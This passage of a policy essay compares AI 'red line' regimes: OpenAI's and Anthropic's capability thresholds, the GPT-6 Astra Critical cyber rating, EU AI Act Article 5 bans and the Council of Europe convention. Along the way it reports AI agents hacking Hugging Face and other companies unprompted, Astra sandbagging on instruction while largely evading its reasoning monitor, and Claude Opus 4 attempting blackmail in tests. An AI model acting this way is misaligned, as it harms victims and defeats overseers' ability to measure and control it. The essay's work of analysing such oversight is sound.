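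Unlike a total ban, this leaves defenders free to use the model. But relying on safeguards is riskier than keeping the capability out of the model, because someone may find a jailbreak after release, or steal the model and remove its training to refuse. A company that judged its safeguards adequate might have to reverse that judgment days later, when it can no longer recall a stolen copy.

The pledge includes a duty to stop, so it is more than a promise to try hard. But the duty applies only if mitigations "cannot" keep the risk below the threshold, and the developer judges whether they can. Before the duty applied, a company would have to conclude that its own engineers had failed, probably after it had already spent a great deal of money on the model.

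### Turning a risk into a capability

Risk here means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A risk threshold sets how much risk is too much. Risk is what people care about, but nobody can estimate it reliably for a new AI model. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a duty begins. Testers can measure capabilities more easily than risk, but capabilities have no obvious cut-off point. A company can use a risk threshold to choose a capability threshold, then base its decisions mainly on the capability threshold.

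A made-up example shows the steps:

1. The company decides that its model may add at most $100 million a year to the expected losses from attacks on a payment network.
2. One successful attack would cost $10 billion. Dividing $100 million by $10 billion gives 0.01, so the model may add one percentage point to the yearly probability of an attack succeeding.
3. Twenty criminal gangs try each year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. Shared among 20 gangs, the extra percentage point comes to 0.05 points each. Each gang's chance may therefore rise from 0.1% to 0.15%, an increase of half.
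4. The company cannot measure real gangs, so it asks testers to attack a replica of the network. Without AI, 10% of them get in. If success on the replica rises in proportion to success in reality, the capability threshold is 15%.

If safeguards prevent 16 of the 20 gangs from getting any help from the model, the other four can gain five times as much before the company reaches its risk threshold. Each one's chance of success may rise by 0.25 percentage points, to 0.35%. The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" therefore raises the limit on the replica test from 15% to 35%. If the safeguards later collapse, all 20 gangs gain 0.25 points each. The probability of a successful attack then rises by five points and the expected loss by $500 million a year, five times what the company was willing to accept.

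The answer also depends heavily on guesses. With 200 gangs instead of 20, and no safeguards, the limit on the replica test would be 10.5%, which testers could hardly distinguish from the 10% who get in without AI. A company that wanted a generous threshold could choose a low number of gangs. Outsiders would struggle to prove that number wrong, and couldn't challenge it at all if they never saw the calculation.

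OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, gives part of such a calculation. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. But it gives no acceptable probability of such harm, so nobody can complete the calculation. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company decides what is sufficient. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks, noted that OpenAI had not included an explanation of how it defined its thresholds, which was called for in the Seoul pledge.

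A threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easier for outsiders to check. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues disagreed about how much weight to give it, because developers can get around it and it can quickly become ineffective. They widely agreed that it should not be the only basis for deciding whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

### How fast is dangerous self-improvement?

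AI that speeds up AI research is a good test of company thresholds because two leading developers have quantified the risk. OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels for each danger. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For self-improvement, "High" means that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

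A model reaches "Critical" if it can work as a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it brings about a new generation of models in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to its model o3, which would take four weeks at the faster pace. That implies 20 weeks in 2024, so the rate would rise from about 2.6 generations a year to 13.

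Anthropic set its threshold at two years of scaling in one year, where "scaling" roughly means growth in the computing power used for training and in how efficiently developers use it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of OpenAI's definition, puts Anthropic's threshold at 2x and OpenAI's at 5x.

| | OpenAI's "Critical" | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as progress | A generation of models | Scaling |
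| Speed-up | 5 times | 2 times |
| Time to make one year's worth of earlier progress | About 10 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Earlier progress packed into six months | 2.5 years | 1 year |

On these figures, progress would reach Anthropic's threshold at a much lower speed. But the two numbers are not quite comparable, because scaling mostly measures what developers put into a model, while a generation measures the resulting improvement. If twice as much scaling produced less than twice as much improvement, the gap between the thresholds would be even wider.

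The critique's main objection is that OpenAI's definition takes effect too late. By the critique's estimate, about three years' worth of progress could build up before the company had to act. This assumes that "several months" means about seven, the time three years of progress would take at five times the normal speed. Three months would allow only one and a quarter years of progress. The framework doesn't specify the number of months, so OpenAI could choose either. The "superhuman" test could take effect earlier, but the framework doesn't specify whom the agent must outperform or at what.

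The critique proposes that OpenAI instead halt when an independent body finds that a model's "time horizon" has passed two months. METR measures time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. This trigger is much easier to check, but a model could be good at long tasks without speeding up research by any particular amount. In 2026, campaigners also proposed a common self-improvement threshold for all developers.

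OpenAI changed how it treats self-replication in 2025. Its first framework had a single category, "Model Autonomy", which covered self-improvement, self-replication and long tasks without human direction. The second version made self-improvement a category of its own and moved self-replication to a list of topics for further research, where it has no "High" or "Critical" level. The ministers in Seoul had named self-replication as a possible severe risk only 11 months earlier. OpenAI argued that it did not yet understand the danger well enough to set formal thresholds. That may be true, but the change also meant that no level of self-replication ability would, by itself, oblige OpenAI to stop.

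The 2025 thresholds were still in use when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, places Astra below even the "High" level for self-improvement. One of the tests used 41 real faults from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken its staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05% (32 out of 41), and OpenAI judged that this still fell short of "High". Readers have to trust OpenAI about where the threshold belongs.

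### When a model reached "Critical"

Astra's cyber abilities were a harder test of the thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The prescribed response was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

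That standard did not exist when OpenAI published the framework in April 2025. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It tightened security and began to monitor all uses of Astra as an agent. It paused internal work with Astra only where that work did not meet the new requirements.

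OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. The pause began after other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so it was not simply a response to the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds.

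OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a smaller group of users. The release came 27 days after the first warning.

Whether OpenAI kept its own rule depends on how one reads it. On a strict reading, the company should have stopped developing Astra on 7 August and resumed only after writing down what a Critical standard required. On a looser reading, the duty to halt began only with a confirmed rating, and by then OpenAI did not have to halt because it had described the safeguards it considered necessary. The framework's wording supports the looser reading, since "Critical" describes a capability that a model has. But the framework also requires extra safeguards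 during development for models "forecasted to reach" that level, which is roughly what OpenAI provided in August. OpenAI's handling of the promised update is harder to defend, because the company was still rewriting the framework two weeks before it confirmed the rating.

OpenAI deserves credit for rating Astra Critical. Irregular, a security company that tested the model before release, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and OpenAI could have cited that result to avoid the label. It instead relied on its own specialists, who had watched the model break out of a hardened browser and take control of a hardened operating system.

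Irregular's other results, which OpenAI published with the model, do show a large gain in ability. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra's successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges that Irregular classed as "Elite".

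The evidence about the safeguards is mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests written to get round its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further layers of protection back up those refusals. Four outside companies looked for serious jailbreaks and reported none. But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. One of OpenAI's monitors checks the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol.

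The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a short time with Astra before release. It found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether the model did so. The institute could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, the setting in which a cyberattack would most likely happen. The problem affects thresholds as well as safeguards. If a model deliberately did badly on a capability test, a company could place it below a threshold that it had crossed. OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch a model doing this reliably.

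OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended the release, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The UK institute tested the model, but the framework gave no outside body the power to stop the release.

### Who should set the thresholds?

The Astra case provides some evidence for leaving thresholds to companies. OpenAI announced its first warning a day after reaching the conclusion, based on tests from the previous few days. No regulator could have known that soon without working inside the company. Developers can see a model's private reasoning and test versions that lack the usual refusals. They also control the training run, so they can pause it without waiting for a court order.

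The thresholds also delayed the company's frontier research and increased its computing needs. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring during training and testing uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have chosen less burdensome measures.

Speed also mattered in Seoul. About ten weeks after the Beijing scientists met, sixteen companies from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates committed to setting thresholds, while the ministers produced only a plan. Company frameworks are easy to revise, whereas a parliament could not replace a test every few months. For Astra, OpenAI dropped two cyber tests that had become too easy and added harder ones.

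Companies can also weaken the limits they set for themselves as easily as they strengthen them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but that under the second version of its framework it might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. However, the framework's text allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A single careless competitor could still lead OpenAI to loosen the limit. The Seoul pledge allows such revisions, as long as companies explain them publicly.

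The other weakness is that companies assess themselves. According to the critique of the self-improvement threshold, the report on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, listed outside evaluators for every tracked danger except self-improvement. In response to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Tech Policy Press published an argument that government, academia and civil society should set and oversee thresholds. Anthropic had reported "concerning behavior" in that model, including attempts at blackmail during tests, but it alone decided that the findings were acceptable.

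An outside regulator could let companies propose thresholds, write the tests and measure capabilities, but decide for itself whether each threshold is strict enough and whether the safeguards suffice. This would preserve most of the companies' technical advantage. The process would be somewhat slower, and the regulator would need staff who could challenge a developer's evidence. The Venice statement of the Beijing scientists' group proposed something similar in September 2024.

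The frameworks have begun to be a regulatory matter. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit a California transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the company has also called for common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work, because a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. The proposal left open where the thresholds should be and how a developer would pass.

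## The EU AI Act: from "red lines" to prohibited practices

The European Union's AI Act bans ten practices, officially called "prohibited AI practices", and a company that breaks a ban can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide yearly turnover. An expert group advising the European Commission, the EU's executive, had started work on "red lines" in 2018, but the ethics guidelines it published in April 2019 no longer used the phrase.

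### The phrase that disappeared

The High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members, including 23 from companies and only four specialists in ethics. One of the four was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. By his account, he and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando were responsible for defining what nobody in Europe should do with AI. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two held workshops and drew up several limits, which covered research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. The final version uses neither that term nor "non-negotiable" and refers to "concerns" and "tensions" instead.

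Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave the reporters a similar account. She named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association Digitaleurope, as the person who made sure the phrase was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Before the guidelines appeared, Metzinger (2019) had also written, in slides for a March 2019 European Parliament panel, that they were "strongly industry-dominated" and no longer had any non-negotiable red lines.

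Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, came closest to replying. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the group adopted the text by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but none did. On the most disputed subjects, such as whether to mention artificial general intelligence, opinions often did not divide between industry and everyone else.

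This makes a simple industry takeover less plausible, but it doesn't contradict what Metzinger and Pachl said about the phrase. Metzinger signed the text, but he called it "a compromise of which I am not proud" in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. A consensus rule also makes a word easier to remove than to keep, because a large minority can hold up the text until it is removed.

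The published drafts show that the softer wording came early. In December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on AI published a consultation draft that already had the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". Members admitted that they "did not reach agreement" on how far the listed areas raised concerns. The draft still had some firm wording, including that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". But in the section on scoring, the group mostly asked for transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out.

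The final guidelines moved the concerns to a closing section of examples. They also added a general rule that an AI system "should not proceed in that form" if its developers cannot find an ethically acceptable trade-off. They describe some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so Metzinger was not quite right that everything had become negotiable. But the rule does not specify any practices, and it leaves developers to decide when it applies. The guidelines were also voluntary, so a company could ignore them without penalty.

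Another member, Gry Hasselbalch, took a milder view in *A human centric approach to AI*, calling the negotiation a success. Hasselbalch expected the concerns to return in the group's policy recommendations, because citizen scoring and autonomous weapons needed regulation as well as ethics.

### The bans return

They returned in June 2019, when the same expert group recommended that the EU explore binding rules on the critical concerns, as Smuha records. In *Algorithmic accountability*, the digital rights organisation Access Now also urged the Commission to lay down red lines. Ethicists from the expert group later complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission's White Paper of February 2020 had left out crucial issues.

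In April 2021 the Commission proposed an AI Act that would prohibit four practices: subliminal manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of certain groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places. The European Parliament and the member states' governments negotiated for three years and adopted the Act in 2024 with eight prohibited practices.

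They widened some of the original bans. The proposed ban on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm, and they extended it to deception and financial harm. They also extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to include companies. But the limits that Metzinger listed had very different outcomes.

| Limit discussed in the expert group | Treatment in the 2024 Act |
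|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | None; the Act exempts purely military systems |
| Citizen scoring | Prohibited if the score leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment |
| Automated identification by facial recognition | Live use by police in public prohibited, with exceptions; most other uses regulated |
| AI systems that operate in disguise | Duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI |

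Commercial and government interests explain much of this pattern. Few European companies made money from scoring citizens, so a ban cost industry little, while police forces wanted facial recognition and armies wanted autonomous weapons. The forum also mattered. The expert group worked by consensus, whereas the EU can pass a law like this with a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, so no single government could veto the bans.

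### What Article 5 forbids, and to whom

The bans are in Article 5 of the Act. There were eight until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two, which have applied since 2 December 2026. In shortened form, Article 5 now prohibits:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm
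- making realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent (added in 2026)
- making child sexual abuse material (added in 2026)
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
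- sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

Article 5 prohibits things that people and organisations do, whereas the Beijing scientists wrote sentences with an AI system as the subject. Most of the bans cover placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service, and using it. The bans apply to "providers", who develop a system or have it developed and then supply it under their own name, and "deployers", who use one professionally.

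Suppose a company in Lyon develops software that scores citizens in a way Article 5 prohibits. The company breaks no ban while it only builds and tests the software in its laboratory, because the Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. If it offers the software for sale, it breaks the ban on placing such systems on the market. If a city council buys and runs the software, the council breaks the ban on use. A company that wrote the software for its own staff would break the ban on putting it into service. The Act would still apply to a company that moved to California but kept selling to the council. The duties on deployers don't cover a person who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes.

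### Manipulation, inside and outside the ban

A regulator has to establish four things to prove a breach of the manipulation ban:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
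4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A hypothetical lender's chatbot tells pensioners that the government will freeze their savings tomorrow unless they sign a loan agreement today. The claim is false, and the company designed the chatbot to make it. Frightened customers sign loans they would otherwise have refused, and some lose their homes. All four elements are present. The company could not defend itself by arguing that it never meant to distort anyone's judgment, because the effect is enough.

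A shoe shop's chatbot might falsely tell a customer that only two pairs are left, leading her to buy a €60 pair she would not otherwise have bought. The first three elements are arguably present, but a €60 loss is hardly significant harm. The shop is probably outside Article 5, although consumer law may still punish it for the lie.

Harm therefore separates a prohibited practice from ordinary sharp selling. It is also the hardest element to judge when many people each lose a little. If the shop's chatbot tricked a million customers out of €60 each, the total loss would be €60 million. The customers' lawyer could point out that the ban also covers harm to a "group of persons", while the shop's lawyer would reply that nobody suffered much.

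### Social scoring, inside and outside the ban

The social scoring ban applies only when someone uses AI to evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to unfavourable treatment. That treatment must also occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

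The ban would cover a city housing office that used AI to score residents on five years of library fines and social media posts, then moved low scorers to the bottom of the queue for a flat. The data describes social behaviour over a period of time, low scorers are treated unfavourably, and library fines are unrelated to housing.

The ban on social scoring would not normally cover a bank that scores applicants on five years of loan repayments and charges a higher interest rate to those who often paid late. The data and the decision both concern credit, and the higher rate reflects a higher risk. The Act still treats credit scoring as "high-risk", a category with duties such as testing and human oversight. The bank could fall under the ban if it added applicants' holiday photos to the score, because they have nothing to do with credit. A landlord who used relevant data could also fall under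 it by refusing ever to house someone over one late payment, because unfair treatment can come from either unrelated data or a disproportionate penalty.

The expert group's draft sentence about systematic scoring by government was shorter than Article 5 and sounded stricter. But it did not cover companies, and a tax office that ranks returns by fraud risk could arguably have violated it. Article 5 is longer because it has to distinguish abusive scores from the many that governments and companies already use.

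### Police cameras and national security

The ban on live biometric identification has the longest list of exceptions. In June 2023 Parliament voted for a ban without any, but governments wanted to keep the technology for serious cases. Under the compromise, police may use it if this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
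- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of 16 types of serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

The police also need a national law that permits the practice, an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights, and advance authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data.

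Police in a country with such a law could therefore scan faces at a railway station to find a murder suspect, but not to find a shoplifter. They could still search recordings for the shoplifter, because the ban covers only live identification, but the Act treats such searches as high-risk and attaches conditions to them. The ban also covers only the use of these systems, so a company may still sell the cameras and software.

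The Act leaves a still larger gap by excluding AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would not require an intelligence service to get a court's permission to run the same cameras at the same station, although other laws may restrict this. The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion somewhat, since the Act applies once the police use the system for ordinary law enforcement.

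The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, so the negotiators had limited freedom to include it in the Act. Excluding it probably also made the Act easier for governments to accept, and critics may see it as a concession to win their votes. Whatever the reason, the exclusion means that Article 5 does not set red lines in the strict sense for the state's most powerful users of AI.

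### Fines, guidelines and enforcement

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion can be fined up to €70 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies for other breaches, but not for prohibited practices. Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public authorities, which weakens the bans when a government breaks them.

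The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules on fines did not apply until 2 August. The European Commission issued its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) on 4 February, two days after the bans began to apply. Versions in all official EU languages followed on 29 July, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecommunications regulator. The guidelines explain how the Commission reads each ban, which gives companies and regulators a common starting point for interpreting words like "significant", but they are not binding. Regulators have to assess each case on its facts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what Article 5 means. The Beijing and Seoul texts did not delegate such decisions.

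Delegation helps only if the delegated powers are used, and enforcement was slow to start. EU lawmakers acknowledged in the preamble to the Omnibus that member states had been late in setting up the authorities that supervise the Act. They justified the two new bans by the spread of abusive image tools and did not cite any case brought under the existing eight.

The Omnibus also strengthens central enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. If a company under investigation offers commitments, the office can make them binding and fine the company for breaking them.

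### Frontier models get duties instead of bans

None of the ten bans mentions self-replication, cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The Act addresses the most capable models through its threshold of 10^25 computing operations used in training. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (adjustable internal values) in a model times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens would need 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. A model of the same size trained on 17 trillion tokens would need 1.02 × 10^25 operations and cross the threshold, although the two models would be almost equally capable.

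Because computation is a rough guide, a model above the threshold is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The developer of a model with this status must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, less than half the rate for a prohibited practice. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but the Act does not list any capability for which it must do so.

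The details are in a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These are fairly close to the Beijing scientists' concerns. But each company that signs the chapter writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk, explains them, and commits not to proceed if its model fails them. So OpenAI's Astra, which the company itself rated "Critical" for cyberattacks, would not cross any capability limit in EU law.

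The Code resembles the Seoul pledge but has more force. Companies that sign give their frameworks to the AI Office, which can question them, and those that don't sign must show another way that they meet the Act's duties. Still, in the preamble to the Omnibus, EU lawmakers say such codes have "limited legal effect". They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, which could have given it general validity across the EU.

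### Why the drafters banned uses

One reason is that they modelled the AI Act on EU product safety law, which judges a product largely by its intended purpose. A social scoring system has a purpose that legislators can condemn, but the same general-purpose model may write software for a hospital and help a thief. The rules on such models also came late. The Commission proposed the Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the negotiators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models to an Act that already had its structure.

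Use bans are also easier to defend in court than capability bans. A ban restricts the freedom to do business, so EU law requires it to be proportionate. For social scoring or facial recognition, lawmakers could point to people whose existing rights the practice violates. A capability ban would also stop harmless and useful work, in order to prevent a harm that may never happen. In 2024, there was also no accepted test for most of the dangerous capabilities.

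Industrial interests added to this pressure. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying AI products and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building such models at the time. Since these governments opposed even binding duties for such companies, they would have been very unlikely to accept a ban on what the companies' models could do.

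Banning uses of AI leaves a gap, because the ban depends on a person using the system in a prohibited way. When the OpenAI and Anthropic agents hacked into companies in 2026, no person had told them to, so even an Article 5 ban on using AI for cyberattacks would have fitted that case badly.

### The 2026 bans come closer to a capability limit

The Omnibus did not change the wording or starting date of the eight original bans. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The list of prohibitions grew while lawmakers delayed other parts of the Act. A short list of bans needs fewer technical standards than the rules for high-risk systems, and few politicians wanted to oppose a ban on software that undresses people in photographs.

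Timing also helped. The Commission's original proposal, in November 2025, did not contain the new bans. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to produce sexualised images of real people, which caused an international outcry. Parliament passed its amendments in March, and lawmakers completed the regulation in July. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the members who led the negotiations, said he was proud that Parliament had fought for the ban.

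Lawmakers still avoided banning a capability outright. They wrote in the preamble that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. But a provider can now break Article 5 because of what its system is able to do. This happens if three conditions are met:

1. The system's design, training or capabilities make forbidden images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.
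2. Users can get that result without significant technical changes.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

An app sold for undressing people without their consent is illegal because of its purpose alone. A general image editor would also be illegal if it had no filter and undressed a colleague in 30 out of 100 photographs on a simple request. The editor could stay on sale if its maker added up-to-date filters that stopped nearly all such requests and fixed the weaknesses that people reported, even if the underlying model could still make the images. Professional users break the ban only if they set out to create the forbidden material.

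A provider of a general image editor can comply with these bans by adding safeguards, and an intimate image of an adult is lawful if the person shown consents. *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act, describes Article 5 as admitting "no compliance route", which is wrong for these bans. Their structure is very close to the Seoul phrase "unless adequately mitigated", but under Article 5 a regulator decides whether the safeguards are adequate, and a company that misjudges this can be fined 7% of its turnover.

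A drafter could replace intimate images with cyberattacks or biological weapons and keep the rest of the formula. Deciding how many failures to tolerate is harder. Under the Omnibus, safeguards can count as adequate if they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material, so a filter that fails once in 10,000 attempts might pass. One failure of an image filter can seriously harm the person in the picture, but one failure to block a request for help with a biological weapon could kill thousands of people.

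## The Council of Europe convention: a treaty that binds states and lets them decide about companies

The EU's bans apply to companies directly, but a treaty normally binds only the states that join it. The governments that drafted the first binding international treaty on AI therefore had to settle how to deal with companies, and they let each government decide what to do about those on its territory.

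The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title also mentions human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

### Twenty-one signatures, one ratification

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay. The EU signed for matters within its own powers, and none of its member countries has signed separately.

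A state that has signed the treaty must also ratify it before it has to carry it out, and so far only the EU has done so. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May 2026.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and enters into force at least three months later, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them members, and the convention cannot enter into force before February 2027. Switzerland may be one of the next to ratify. Its path to ratification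 was on the agenda of a September 2026 conference in Zurich, announced in the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

### What Article 3 requires

Article 3 of the convention treats governments and companies differently. Each party "shall apply" the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. If a city hires a security company to run its cameras, the state has the same duties as if the city ran them itself.

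For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must also file a declaration that chooses between two methods:

- applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to companies
- taking "other appropriate measures".

Chapters II to VI contain nearly all of the treaty's substance, including privacy, equality, remedies and risk assessment. The treaty doesn't list what the second method must include. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) states that a party must do more than acknowledge a risk, but need not pass a new law and may use voluntary measures. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but a government that relied on a voluntary code would cite it.

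A party can change its declaration at any time. The drafters expected governments that chose the second method to develop their approach as they regulated companies more. But nothing in Article 3 prevents a government that chose full application from switching to "other appropriate measures".

Even the first method places no duty directly on companies. It obliges the state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so an existing law may be enough. The weapons conventions also apply to companies through national law, but they specify the acts that each state must forbid.

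Article 3 also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that a company keeps in its laboratory would usually fall outside the treaty. The treaty might still cover a test in which AI agents broke into another company's computers and reached people's private data.

### The dispute over companies

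The chair of the negotiating committee began with a treaty that covered both public and private actors. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), dated 30 June, applied to activities involving AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) kept almost the same words the following January. In July, the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered any system that could interfere with human rights, whoever ran it.

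By then the United States was leading a push to exclude private companies, according to a June 2023 Euractiv article reproduced in the LessWrong post *EU's AI ambitions at risk*. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover the public and private sectors by default. According to National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, the Americans later asked for an "opt-in", under which the treaty would cover a country's companies only if its government chose to include them. The Commission offered a temporary "opt-out" from some obligations.

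The two proposals differ mainly in whether the treaty covers a country's companies when its government does nothing. They are covered under an opt-out but not under an opt-in. An opt-out also means that a government that wants to exempt its companies has to do so openly, which it may find embarrassing.

The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December set out three options. Option A covered everyone. Option B covered public authorities and required each party to take "appropriate steps" about companies. Option C covered everyone in principle, but parties would address the risks from companies "progressively". The final text is closest to Option B but adds the declaration, in which every party must state its choice, so there is no default.

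The United States, home to most leading AI developers, had a strong interest in the outcome. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* recounts that three technology industry groups wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken to oppose binding duties for companies. They feared that giving regulatory authority to an unelected European body would weaken American leadership in AI. They were responding to a letter from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group that wanted Blinken to oppose exempting companies.

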